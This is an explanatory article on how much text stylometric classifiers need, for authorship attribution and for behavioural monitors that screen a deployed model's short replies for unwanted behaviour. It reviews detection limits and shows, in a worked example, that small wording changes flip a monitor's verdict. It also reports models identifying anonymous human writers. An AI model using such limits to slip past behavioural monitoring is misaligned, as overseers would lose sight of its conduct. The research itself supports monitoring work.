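# How much text a style-based classifier of model behaviour needs

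## What is a style-based classifier, and what counts as enough text?

A style-based classifier is a program that sorts texts by how they are written. It measures features such as how often the word "of" occurs or how many commas a sentence has, and uses them to infer whether the source is a particular person, a particular AI model, or a model in a particular state. *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods* (Stamatatos, 2008) traces this kind of measurement, called stylometry, to an 1887 study of Shakespeare's plays. The most influential work came in 1964, when Mosteller and Wallace used the frequencies of a few common words to distinguish between the candidate authors of the *Federalist Papers*, American political essays, twelve of which both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison claimed to have written.

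The method rests on two assumptions, which Mikros (2025) sets out for courtroom work in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*. The first is that each person uses language in a distinctive way, and the second is that the distinctive features recur consistently enough across that person's texts to allow comparison. Length matters for the second assumption, because a habit that appears once in 500 words is little help with a 40-word reply.

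Researchers now apply the same idea to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. One use is a behavioural monitor, which checks a deployed model's outputs and raises an alarm when they suggest that the model has a given behaviour or has changed. Many of these outputs are brief responses (under about 100 tokens). A token is the unit of text a language model processes, often a word or part of one.

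### From a reply to a verdict

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used a set of features small enough to follow by hand. They wanted to know whether AI coding assistants lose their usual cautious manner during long working sessions, and they reduced each reply to six numbers:

- hedging phrases per 100 characters, such as "as an AI"
- expressive phrases per 100 characters, such as "I prefer"
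- a 1 if the reply commits to a named favourite, with an expressive phrase and no hedge, and otherwise a 0
- the number of em dashes
- the number of blank lines between paragraphs
- the logarithm of the length in characters.

Suppose a user asks an assistant what its favourite programming language is, and the reply is 200 characters long. It contains "I prefer" once, names Python, and has one em dash, no hedge and no blank line. The weights and threshold below are invented.

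1. Count the features. In the order above, the reply becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0 and 2.3.
2. Turn the counts into a score. Give the expressive rate a weight of 2, the hedging rate −2, the commitment marker 1, each em dash 0.5, and the last two features nothing. The score is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.
3. Compare the score with a threshold. If the threshold is 2.2, the classifier flags the reply.

A single phrase can decide the verdict on 200 characters. Removing the em dash lowers the score to 2.0, so the reply passes. Also replacing "I prefer" with wording outside the phrase lists removes the commitment marker and lowers the score to 0.5.

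Ding and colleagues looked for the direction in which 600 replies varied most, and found that a separate AI judge had more often rated replies further along it as out of character. They did not set a threshold. A working classifier learns its weights from reference text, which consists of texts of known origin from each class. Stamatatos distinguishes two ways of using it. Some methods join all of an author's texts into one file and extract a single profile. Others treat each text as a separate example and use a learning algorithm to find the boundary between the classes.

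The scoring rule can be simple. Burrows's Delta, a standard measure in literary studies, uses the most frequent words (originally 150). It calculates how many standard deviations each word's rate in the disputed text is above or below the norm, and does the same for each candidate. It then averages the absolute differences between the disputed text and each candidate, and selects the candidate with the smallest average.

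Detectors of AI writing fit the same pattern. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, describe them as scoring each passage and labelling it "machine" if the score is above a threshold. In their analysis, the score is an average over the passage's tokens. The detectors they test base it on how predictable the tokens are to a language model rather than on counted habits.

### Style features, and what separates style from content

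A style feature is a countable property of how someone or something writes. The classic kind is function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns. Writers use them largely without thinking, whatever the subject. Stamatatos found published English lists ranging from 150 to 675 function words. A recent list in *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) has 390 words and 69 phrases such as "instead of".

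Character sequences are cruder but often work better. With spaces shown as underscores, the three-character sequences in "the end" are "the", "he_", "e_e", "_en" and "end". Counts of such sequences capture word endings, punctuation, capitals and spelling slips without grammar software. Syntactic features record parts of speech or the shape of phrases, so they need that software, and its mistakes add noise to the counts.

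Punctuation and formatting features include dashes, lists, bold type, greetings and paragraph length. Stamatatos considers structural features like these particularly important in very short texts, where wording alone cannot adequately represent the style.

Learned embeddings replace named features with a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. The network has usually been trained to place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart. Its verdicts are hard to explain. Learned embeddings improve on counting, but by less than one might expect. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested 40 models and found no overall winner. On their 100-point scale, the best style embedding scored about 51, counts of short sequences 41 and function words 36. A large general-purpose embedding, trained to capture meaning, scored 35.

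That last figure reflects the difference between style and content. Content is what a text is about, and style is how it is written. The two overlap, and Rivera Soto and colleagues doubt that they can be fully separated. If one candidate's reference texts are all about politics and the other's are all about sport, a classifier can do very well by topic alone. Researchers therefore train some embeddings on pairs of texts by the same author on different topics.

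Language models show the same mixture. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to recognise which model had produced a reply. Shuffling the words of each reply barely lowered accuracy, so word choice carried much of the signal. But the classifier still did well above chance when another model summarised the replies, which removes most of the original wording. If a behavioural monitor's known examples of an unwanted behaviour come mostly from conversations about one subject, its classifier may therefore learn the subject rather than the behaviour.

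### What a user may want to know

"Who wrote this?" covers several different tasks, and a length that is enough for one may be far too short for another.

- Which of these candidates wrote the text? This is authorship attribution. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, separate the closed case, where the true author is certainly on the list, from the open case, where "none of them" is a possible answer.
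- Do two texts have the same writer? This is authorship verification, as *Sui Generis* (2024), a study of Latin texts, defines it.
- Did a human or an AI write it? Most research treats this as a choice between two classes.
- Which model wrote it? Sun and colleagues put this question about five chatbots, among them ChatGPT and Claude.
- Has the model changed? A company that rents access to a model may want to know whether the provider has quietly altered it. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a system that checks for this every few hours.
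- Is the model behaving in a certain way? Ding and colleagues' work on assistants that drop their cautious manner is an example.

Labelled text is harder to get for the last task than for the others. The identity of an author or a model is a matter of fact, and anyone with access to a model can generate as much labelled text from it as their budget allows. But deciding whether a reply shows a behaviour often takes judgement, so somebody has to define the behaviour and label examples before there is any reference text. If the behaviour is rare, examples will also be scarce.

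### Three different amounts of text

A requirement of "1,000 tokens" might mean a single passage of that length, 1,000 tokens of reference text for each class, or twenty replies of 50 tokens judged as one sample.

Stamatatos lists the length of the text being classified and the amount of reference text as separate conditions that any evaluation should vary. Sun and colleagues varied them separately, cutting every reply off after a fixed number of tokens in one experiment and changing the number of training samples in another. Accuracy rose with both, but more of one does not make up for a lack of the other. If one coin lands heads half the time and another 60% of the time, we can estimate those rates very precisely from a million practice tosses of each, but we still learn almost nothing from a single new toss about which coin was tossed. Reference text is like the practice tosses, and a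 brief reply is like the new toss.

The last quantity is pooling, the number of texts judged together. Leshin and colleagues' system sends a model 800 requests, each only a few tokens long, and compares all the answers with an earlier set. It can detect that the model has changed, but it gives no result for any single answer. Janga and Zhan make the same distinction between their work, which counts the tokens in one passage, and an earlier theoretical result that counts whole texts.

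Text lengths can be confusing to compare because studies of human writers mostly count words, while studies of language models mostly count tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters or three-quarters of a word, so 100 tokens are about 75 words. By that rule, a 50-token reply has 37 or 38 words and about 200 characters. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 words for its Gemini models.

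The number of words per token depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. When Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the same text could take up to 1.35 times as many tokens. The programmer Simon Willison measured 1.42 times as many on the English text of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. At that ratio, if the old tokenizer gave 75 words per 100 tokens, the new one would give about 53. Reasoning models also use tokens that never appear in the visible answer, so the token count on a bill can overstate how much text a monitor has to work with.

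### Error rates, and why accuracy is not enough

A classifier can flag an innocent text or miss a target text, so two rates are needed to describe its performance. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent texts it flags. The true-positive rate, also called power, is the share of target texts it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a text lowers both rates. Neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all texts that show the behaviour.

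Published results often give accuracy instead, the share of all verdicts that are right, on a test set with equal numbers from each class. With two classes, an accuracy of 95% could mean that the classifier flags every target text and 10% of the innocent ones, or that it misses 10% of the targets and never raises a false alarm. In a system that reads mostly innocent text, the first classifier would raise many false alarms and the second would raise none.

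Balanced test sets make sense in criminal cases because, as Stamatatos points out, a suspect should not be judged more likely to be the author merely because the police hold more of that suspect's writing. But the base rate of the behaviour a monitor is meant to detect may be tiny, and the share of its alarms that are correct depends on that rate. Accuracy is misleading even on a test set with the true mix, because if one text in 100 shows the behaviour, a program that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time.

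A single accuracy figure also averages over text lengths, so a good overall score can coexist with poor results on short texts. Janga and Zhan note that most work on detecting AI writing uses passages of several hundred tokens. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) compared the lengths of texts that a detector classified correctly and incorrectly. The human texts it wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, against 421 for those it cleared. The AI texts it missed averaged 177 words, against 243 for those it caught, and the most common length among the misses was 14 words. Short texts may also differ from long ones in genre, so the comparison cannot show that length alone caused the errors.

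For a given question and stock of reference text, a text is long enough when the classifier catches as many target texts as its user needs and wrongly flags no more of the others than the user can tolerate. Janga and Zhan turn a definition of this kind into a formula for the minimum number of tokens. The definition applies to texts of a certain length in general, and single texts can be exceptions. Stamatatos imagined a program that easily identifies the author of a 100-word text but fails on a 1,000-word text. In 2008 nobody could explain such cases well enough to name a minimum length.

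### An assistant with brief replies

In a hypothetical example, an assistant answers customers' questions, sending a million replies a day that average 50 tokens each. One reply in 1,000 shows a behaviour that the developer does not want, and the behaviour leaves some trace in the reply's style. The developer uses a behavioural monitor that reads every reply and must either flag it or let it pass. The example fixes the base rate at one in 1,000 for convenience, but a real developer would have to estimate it from the same short replies.

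## How much text has it taken to identify human writers?

The hypothetical assistant's replies average 37 or 38 words. Research on human writers began with much longer texts, because it grew out of disputes over plays, essays and novels. Later studies used email-length fragments and single tweets. Their findings seem to conflict, since some researchers report failure at 1,000 words and others report success with fewer than 30. Most of the conflict is explained by differences in the number of candidate writers, the amount of reference text, and whether the classifier was given one message or many.

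### Novels cut to length

Maciej Eder, a researcher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, ran the best-known experiments on length, first presenting them in 2010 and publishing them in full in 2015. Comparing novels with short stories would have mixed up length and genre, so Eder made short samples out of long texts. The Computational Stylistics Group, to which Eder belongs, describes the procedure:

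1. Draw 500 words at random from a text and treat them as an anonymous sample.
2. Let Burrows's Delta choose an author for the sample.
3. Do the same for every text in the collection and record the percentage of right answers.
4. Repeat with 600 words, 700 words and so on, up to 20,000.

In Eder's test on 63 English novels, attribution accuracy rose steeply with sample length and levelled off at around 5,000 words. Eder calls the results below 3,000 words "disastrous", and at 1,000 words more than 60% of the attributions were wrong. He repeated the test on novels in Polish, German, Hungarian and French, and on Latin and ancient Greek texts. For most collections, the curve flattened somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 words. English and Latin poetry needed about 3,500 words, and Latin prose needed the least, about 2,500.

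Words drawn at random from a whole novel are easier to attribute than continuous passages. When Eder cut such passages from the same books, accuracy was lower in every collection and the scores varied more, although samples joined from many separate chunks were still attributed well. The alternation of dialogue and narration in novels may partly explain the difference, but Eder saw the same effect in poetry and non-fiction. An assistant's reply is a continuous passage, so the figures for continuous passages apply.

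An average over 63 novels also hides the differences between them. Eder (2017), in *Short samples in authorship attribution*, therefore tested texts individually, using 100 English novels by 33 authors and 100 Polish novels. Eder took one novel at a time out of the collection, drew 100 samples of random words from it at each length, and counted how many the classifier attributed to the right author. Eder tried several versions of Delta and two general-purpose learning algorithms, each with between 100 and 1,000 of the most frequent words as features.

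For many novels the new threshold was much lower. With Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, accuracy was very poor on the shortest samples, then rose steeply and levelled off before 2,000 words. Novels by Trollope, Thackeray and Chesterton showed the same pattern. George Eliot's *Felix Holt* needed longer samples when the classifier counted fewer different words, and the results for Dickens's *Bleak House* depended heavily on how many different words it counted. Accuracy for John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress* never stabilised, even with very long samples. For a few books, such as Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona*, the classifier failed at every length. The group now says that 1,500 words are sometimes enough, but that even 20,000 are sometimes too few.

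The figure of 2,000 words therefore applies only to texts with a clear signal, and nobody can know in advance whether an anonymous text has one. As a partial remedy, Eder proposed checking whether the classifier is consistent across samples drawn from the disputed text. The score is the sum of the squares of the shares of samples assigned to each candidate. If every sample goes to the same author, the score is 1. If half go to one author, 30% to another and 20% to a third, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. The score for *Catriona* showed that the classifier was inconsistent, which would have warned a user not to trust the verdict. But a classifier that made the same mistake every time would still score 1, and a 38-word reply is too short to yield many different samples.

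By the usual rule of thumb, 2,000 words are about 2,700 tokens, or as much text as 53 of the assistant's replies.

### More candidates and less reference text

Eder could train classifiers on whole novels, but Luyckx and Daelemans (2011), in *The effect of author set size and data size in authorship attribution*, used student essays, so both the disputed text and the reference text were short. Their largest collection had one Dutch essay from each of 145 students, all about the same documentary. They cut each essay into ten pieces of about 140 words, trained a classifier on nine of them (about 1,260 words per student) and tested whether it could identify the author of the tenth.

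The classifier was right about 80% of the time with two candidates, 51% with five, 38% with ten, 18% with 50, and about 11% with all 145. The fragments were the same length throughout. Guessing among 145 students would be right 0.7% of the time, so 140 words clearly contain information about their writer, but not enough to reliably pick one student out of so many.

Luyckx and Daelemans also kept the candidates and the test fragments fixed and varied the amount of reference text. With 145 students, accuracy rose from about 3% with one reference fragment each to about 10% with nine. In a collection of English essays by 13 students, it rose from 27% to about 50% as the reference text grew from a tenth of each student's writing to nine tenths. Even the larger amount of reference text in each experiment is small by the standards of the field, as older rules of thumb that Luyckx and Daelemans cite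 call for 5,000 or 10,000 words per author.

Accuracy also depended on the algorithm. Most of these results come from a nearest-neighbour method with default settings, which labels a fragment according to the most similar reference fragments. Replacing it with a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between classes, raised accuracy on the 145 students from 11% to 24%. A minimum length therefore applies only to a particular method, and an old study may give too high a figure because its classifier was weak.

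Subject matter also affected accuracy. In a third collection, eight students had each written about 9,000 words across nine subjects. The classifier did worse on these students than on the 13 in the English collection, even though it had three times as much reference text for each. When it was tested on one subject at a time, its accuracy ranged from under 30% to 90%. All these accuracy figures are probably too high, because the test fragment often came from the same essay as some of the reference fragments. The classifier could then identify a student by their particular angle on the subject.

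### One tweet, or fifty

Single tweets are shorter than most brief responses. Schwartz, Tsur and colleagues (2013) studied them in *Authorship Attribution of Micro-Messages*, when Twitter still had a limit of 140 characters, or about 35 tokens. Their classifier judged each tweet separately, using sequences of four characters, sequences of two to five words, and patterns of common words with a gap between them. For instance, the pattern "the ... I" matches both "the way I" and "the friends I". They replaced web addresses, numbers, dates and other users' names with placeholders so the classifier could not rely on them.

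With 50 authors, accuracy rose from 50.7% with 50 reference tweets per author to 71.2% with 1,000. With 1,000 authors and 200 reference tweets per author, accuracy was 30.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

These results are much better than the essay results would suggest. Luyckx and Daelemans got 18% with 50 candidates from fragments several times as long as a tweet. A better algorithm explains some of the gap, but the amount of reference text does not, since 50 tweets contain fewer words than nine essay fragments. Schwartz and colleagues found another reason in what they call signatures, which are features that recur in one author's tweets and appear in nobody else's. In a set of 100 authors with 180 tweets each, 81 had a signature in at least 2% of their tweets, and 17 had one in at least 10%. Five authors had signatures in at least half of their tweets and were probably automated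 accounts. One author spelled "you" as "yew", and another ended messages with ".. lal", habits that an essay for a lecturer leaves less room for.

Even so, only 18.6% of the tweets contained a signature at the 2% level. The average accuracy therefore combines tweets that are easy to attribute with tweets that contain very little evidence of who wrote them. This is why the classifier improved so much when it could answer "don't know". With 50 authors and 1,000 reference tweets each, its accuracy on the tweets it answered rose above 91%. Recall, a measure of how many tweets it could still handle, was 60%. With 1,000 authors, it could reach 90% accuracy only at a recall of 18%. A monitor that reads brief replies might get similar results if the behaviour leaves a mark as conspicuous as "yew", but not if it only makes a few ordinary words slightly more common.

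Seven years later, Belvisi, Muhammad and Alonso-Fernandez (2020), in *Forensic Authorship Analysis of Microblogging Texts Using N-Grams and Stylometric Features*, reported accuracies of 92% to 98.5% for up to 40 Twitter users. They had 120 to 200 tweets from each user and merged the 30% set aside for testing into one text. Each verdict therefore rested on 36 to 60 tweets rather than a single one, or 540 to 900 words if a tweet averages 15 words. Their best figure came from counting misspelt words and slang. The tests with sequences of characters or words, which reached 97%, involved only ten users.

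The two Twitter studies also differ in their data and features, so comparing them cannot show how much the merging helped. An experiment on text messages by Ragel and colleagues, which Belvisi and colleagues describe, gives a better indication. It used 20 writers, each with more than 500 reference messages. The classifier was right about 88% of the time when it judged 20 messages from the same person together, and about 41% of the time when it judged one. That difference of 47 percentage points is larger than the gap between the Twitter results, so merging could explain that gap by itself.

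Tweets may also be unusually easy for their length. The *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* (2026) used reviews with a median length of 50 to 60 characters, many full of stock phrases. The researchers concluded that such texts contain too few clues to the author and that adding more posts brought diminishing returns. They now plan to judge several posts together. A customer-service assistant probably uses stock phrases too, so in this respect its replies may resemble the reviews more than the tweets.

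### Do two texts have the same writer?

In authorship verification, a "short" text can mean one of about 4,000 words, the length used in *Generalizing Unmasking for Short Texts* (Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues, 2019).

They adapted a method called unmasking, which Koppel and Schler had developed for whole books in 2004. The idea is that two texts by one author differ in only a few superficial features, while two authors differ in many. The method works as follows:

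1. Divide both texts into chunks, and count the 250 most frequent words in each chunk.
2. Train a classifier to tell the chunks of one text from the chunks of the other, and record its accuracy.
3. Delete the most useful features and train it again.
4. Repeat until no features remain. If accuracy collapses quickly, the two texts probably have the same author.

A 4,000-word text does not contain enough chunks for this. Bevendorff and colleagues therefore built 30 chunks of 700 words from each text by drawing its words at random, starting again with the full text whenever the words ran out. They then averaged the results of several runs.

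The adapted method was about as good as the best alternatives, which were right 75% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers let it leave the least certain half of the cases undecided, it was right every time it said two texts had the same author, but it recognised only 39% of the same-author pairs. The test had 40 such pairs, so it gave only about 16 of these verdicts. A method that was wrong more than 10% of the time could easily get 16 in a row right.

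Bevendorff and colleagues mention a 2015 competition in which the English texts averaged fewer than 400 words and the winning program was 76% accurate. On their own 4,000-word texts, the same program scored 0.79 (on a measure close to accuracy). The two sets of texts were not equally hard, so the similar scores don't show that ten times as much text brings almost no benefit. Bevendorff and colleagues had chosen texts of similar genre and period so that the program could not succeed by recognising the subject.

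### The same methods at four lengths

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) built *AuthBench*, a benchmark of 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages. They sorted the documents into four length classes, which makes it possible to compare lengths within one collection. They tested 47 neural models, without training any of them for the task, and three simpler methods.

In the retrieval test, a model receives one document and ranks 21,808 others by similarity. It succeeds if at least one of the top five is by the same author. In the verification test, it judges whether two documents are by the same author. The score is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs. The best result in each class was as follows.

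| Length class | Tokens | Same author in the top five | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1–10 | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| Medium | 11–100 | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| Long | 101–500 | 43.9% | 6.0% |
| Extra-long | over 500 | 54.3% | 4.8% |

Different models led at different lengths. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that did best on the longest documents, rose from 13.5% on short documents to 54.3% on extra-long ones. Retrieval improved most between the medium and long classes. The assistant's 50-token replies would fall in the medium class, where even the best model failed on nearly four documents in five.

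The verification error rates look surprisingly low next to those of Bevendorff and colleagues, who had far longer texts. One likely reason is that the benchmark pairs each document with all the others, so most pairs by different authors are also in different languages and easy to reject. Even low error rates can mean many mistakes. A model that wrongly accepts 7.8% of 21,808 candidates produces about 1,700 false matches for a single document.

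We also can't attribute the whole increase to length. The best retrieval score was 83.8% for research papers but 8.8% for media reviews, and Huang and colleagues warn that length, genre and language are partly confounded in their collection. Eder avoided this problem by cutting samples of different lengths from the same texts, but used novels, poetry and Latin prose rather than short messages.

### Writers the classifier already knows

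All the classifiers described so far compared a text with other texts that the researchers supplied. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who had written it, with no comparison texts, list of candidates or web access. The texts were private or very recent, so that a model could not have memorised them with their authors' names.

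The most successful model was Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. It identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a machine-learning conference and found the username behind 31% of 1,258 comments on Reddit, a discussion site. With short stories and novel excerpts, it did better on longer texts, identifying the writer of 4 out of 29 texts under 500 words (13.8%) and 13 out of 30 over 4,000 words (43.3%). These samples are small, and the longer texts may have had better-known authors, so the size of the effect of length is uncertain.

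Familiarity with the writer made a larger difference. Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a person from 0 to 3, given only the name. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. In five runs of the Reddit test on the same comments, it was right every time for 92.7% of the comments by the users most familiar to it and 0.4% of those by unfamiliar users. People who had posted more than 500 times in a forum over the past year were identifiable from 69% of their comments there, and people with no recent activity from 2%.

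If a writer's earlier posts were in the model's training data, they act as a huge stock of reference text, which can compensate for a new text being short. Even a short comment has thousands of features, including its spellings, its phrases and the things it mentions. With little reference text, a classifier can interpret only the common ones. A model that has seen years of someone's posts may also recognise an expression that this person uses once a month and hardly anyone else uses, so it can use more of the information in the comment. The same effect explains why Schwartz and colleagues' accuracy on single tweets rose by 20 points with more reference tweets. More reference text does not help if the comment has nothing distinctive in it.

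This only partly helps the assistant's developer, who has plenty of normal replies to train the classifier on but few labelled examples of the unwanted behaviour.

A list of candidates helped here too. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. As with the tweets, a classifier that often fails can still be reliable on the cases it selects. On the recent public texts, the model's stated confidence was 25% or more for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct.

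### How much of this is style?

Some of the success credited to style comes from content. The most obvious clue to a reviewer's identity is a reference to their own work. Desai and colleagues found such references in 106 of 1,559 published reviews. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these and 17% of the others, so about a quarter of its correct answers came from 7% of the reviews. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of a self-citation, because about half of all the reviews appeared to be AI-written, and the models could rarely name the person behind those.

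The researchers tested the role of topic on 34 recent papers about language technology. They gave another model, Claude Opus 5.5, only five keywords describing each paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model read the full text and was asked who wrote it, it was right 76% of the time. So for more than half of these papers, someone who knew the field could have named an author without studying the paper's prose. However, an abstract contains some of the authors' wording, so the 53% may not reflect topic alone.

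Paraphrasing tests how much identification depends on wording, because it changes the wording and keeps most of the content. Desai and colleagues had an AI model rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to recognise. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only slightly on papers, from 34.7% to 31.4%. It fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to about 15% on private reviews. Wording seems to matter a great deal in reviews and very little in papers, although a rewritten text may keep traces of the original style.

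Earlier studies have the same weakness to varying degrees. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their character sequences may pick up a person's favourite topics as well as their style. Luyckx and Daelemans gave all 145 students the same subject, so topic was much less help in identifying the writer, and their accuracies are among the lowest. Monitoring the assistant's behaviour is more like this second study, because the customer's question largely determines what a reply is about.

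The main results side by side:

| Study | Task | Candidates | Reference text | Length judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational Stylistics Group | Attribution, English novels | Authors of 63 novels | Other novels | 1,000 random words | Under 40% |
| Eder | Attribution, English novels | 33 | The other 99 novels | Under 2,000 random words | High for texts with a clear signal; some never correct |
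| Luyckx and Daelemans | Attribution, essays | 2 | About 1,260 words each | 140 words | About 80% |
| Luyckx and Daelemans | Attribution, essays | 145 | About 1,260 words each | 140 words | About 11% |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Attribution, tweets | 50 | 1,000 tweets each | 1 tweet | 71.2% |
| Schwartz and colleagues | Attribution, tweets | 1,000 | 200 tweets each | 1 tweet | 30.3% |
| Belvisi and colleagues | Attribution, tweets | Up to 40 | 84–140 tweets each | 36–60 tweets, merged | 92–98.5% |
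| Ragel and colleagues, cited by Belvisi and colleagues | Attribution, text messages | 20 | Over 500 messages each | 1 message; 20 messages | 41%; 88% |
| Bevendorff and colleagues | Verification, literary texts | Same author or not | One text of 4,000 words | 4,000 words | 75–80% |
| Huang and colleagues | Retrieval, mixed genres | 21,808 documents | The candidate documents | 11–100 tokens; over 500 tokens | 22.0%; 54.3% (in top five) |
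| Desai and colleagues | Naming the author, stories | No list | The model's training data | Under 500 words; over 4,000 words | 13.8%; 43.3% |
| Desai and colleagues | Naming the user, Reddit | No list | The model's training data | 1 comment | 31% |

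## Why does accuracy rise with length, and how fast?

A longer text is easier to classify because chance plays a smaller part in it. Of the two coins in the earlier example, one lands heads half the time and the other 60% of the time. In ten tosses, the fair coin gives six or more heads 38% of the time. In 1,000 tosses, it would almost never give 600 or more. The difference between the coins stays at 10 percentage points, but with more tosses, each coin's share of heads tends to get closer to its true value. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of tosses, so four times as many tosses halve it. About 250 tosses are enough to recognise the 60% coin four times out of five while mistaking the fair coin for it once in a hundred.

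If every token adds a small, noisy clue to a style score, the average over 200 tokens varies less from text to text than the average over 50.

### The minimum-length formula

Janga and Zhan derive their formula for any detector whose score is an average over tokens. It uses these quantities:

- μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the per-token score in innocent text.
- μ₁ and σ₁ are the same for target text, where μ₁ is higher than μ₀. The difference μ₁ − μ₀, measured against the spread, is the separation.
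- α is the false-positive rate the user will accept, and 1 − β is the true-positive rate the user needs.
- z₁₋α is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal (bell-shaped) distribution exceeds with probability α. For 1% it is 2.33. In the same way, z₁₋β is 0.84 for a true-positive rate of 80%.
- ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that corrects for dependence between tokens.
- n is the length in tokens, and n* is the smallest length that is enough.

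The derivation has four steps.

1. Average the scores of n tokens. Across innocent texts, this average centres on μ₀ with a standard deviation of σ₀/√(ρn).
2. Set the threshold at μ₀ + z₁₋α σ₀/√(ρn), so that a share α of innocent texts exceeds it.
3. Target texts centre on μ₁ with a standard deviation of σ₁/√(ρn). For a share 1 − β of them to exceed the threshold, it must lie at least z₁₋β of these standard deviations below μ₁.
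4. The gap between the two means must therefore be at least (z₁₋α σ₀ + z₁₋β σ₁)/√(ρn). Solving for n gives

n* = (1/ρ) × ((z₁₋α σ₀ + z₁₋β σ₁)/(μ₁ − μ₀))²

Janga and Zhan tested the formula on simulated scores with both standard deviations set to 1, a separation of 0.25 and a ρ of about 0.54. With a separation this small, the best guess from a single token would be right only 55% of the time. For 1% false positives and 80% power, the formula gives ((2.33 + 0.84)/0.25)²/0.54, or about 298 tokens. In the simulation, 300 tokens was the shortest length they tried that reached 80% power. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show how well the formula works on real text, because they generated the scores to fit its assumptions.

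Changing one quantity at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Case | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Separation 0.25, 1% false positives, 80% power, ρ = 0.54 | 298 |
| Separation halved to 0.125 | about 1,190 |
| Separation doubled to 0.5 | about 75 |
| False positives cut to 0.1% | about 460 |
| Power raised to 95% | about 470 |
| Independent tokens (ρ = 1) | about 160 |

Halving the separation quadruples the length needed, but cutting false positives to a tenth increases it by only about half. Few values of a normal distribution lie far from its mean, so moving the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations removes nine tenths of the false positives. Real scores may include more extreme values than a normal distribution would. Janga and Zhan found that the normal curve fitted the tails of one detector's scores poorly, so the figure of 460 is less reliable than 1,190.

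With the original settings, the true-positive rate for 50-token replies is 15% by the formula and 14.8% in the simulation. Catching 80% of target replies at that length would require a separation of about 0.61, nearly two and a half times the original value.

### Why 50 tokens count as fewer than 50

Tokens in a text depend on one another. After "New", the token "York" adds little evidence about style, and a reply that has begun a bulleted list will probably contain several more bullets. Averaging cancels less of the error when the scores of neighbouring tokens tend to be high or low together.

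Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. According to *Effective sample size* in the manual for Stan, a statistical modelling program, the error of an estimate shrinks with the square root of this number rather than of the raw count.

In Janga and Zhan's simulation, each token's score has a correlation of 0.3 with the next, 0.09 with the one after that, 0.027 with the third, and so on. Summing these correlations on both sides of a token gives about 0.86, so the variance of the average is about 1.86 times what it would be if the tokens were independent. This makes ρ 1/1.86, or 0.54, and a 50-token reply carries as much information as 27 independent tokens. If the correlation between neighbours were 0.6, ρ would be 0.25, and the minimum length would rise from 298 tokens to about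 640.

Janga and Zhan chose the value 0.3 for their simulation, and a real style feature may depend on its neighbours more or less than that. The dependence itself is well established. *Analyzing Word Frequencies in Large Text Corpora Using Inter-Arrival Times and Bootstrapping* reports that treating words as independent draws makes far too many of them look unexpectedly frequent. A classifier that treats words this way would be overconfident for the same reason.

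### A check on real scores

Janga and Zhan also applied the formula to a real detector of AI writing. The detector uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to calculate how probable each token is given the tokens before it, and scores a passage by averaging the logarithms of these probabilities. At 200 tokens, human passages had a mean score of −3.46 (standard deviation 0.42), and machine passages had a mean of −3.00 (standard deviation 0.46).

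These standard deviations describe whole passages, so they already include the effects of length and dependence. The formula then gives a multiplier for the current length. For 5% false positives and 80% power, the multiplier is ((1.645 × 0.42 + 0.842 × 0.46)/0.46)², or about 5.5. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,100 tokens, the length of 22 of the assistant's replies. With 1% false positives, the same calculation gives about 1,760 tokens.

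Both figures are extrapolations, since the longest passages in the study had 200 tokens. At that length, the fitted model predicted that the detector would catch 31% of machine texts, but the detector actually caught 36%.

The formula fails at 10 tokens. Human text had a mean of −5.48 (standard deviation 1.37) and machine text a mean of −5.35 (standard deviation 1.15). These figures give a multiplier of about 600, which implies a minimum length of 6,000 tokens for the same detector, rather than 1,100.

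The formula assumes that the means and standard deviations per token are the same at every length, but here they changed with length. GPT-2 has almost no context at the start of a passage, so it gives low probabilities to both human and machine tokens. The gap between the two means was only 0.13 at 10 tokens, compared with 0.46 at 200. Early tokens therefore seem to carry less evidence than later ones. Some of the change may instead come from the mix of human passages, since news articles made up a third of them at 10 tokens but only 2.5% at 200.

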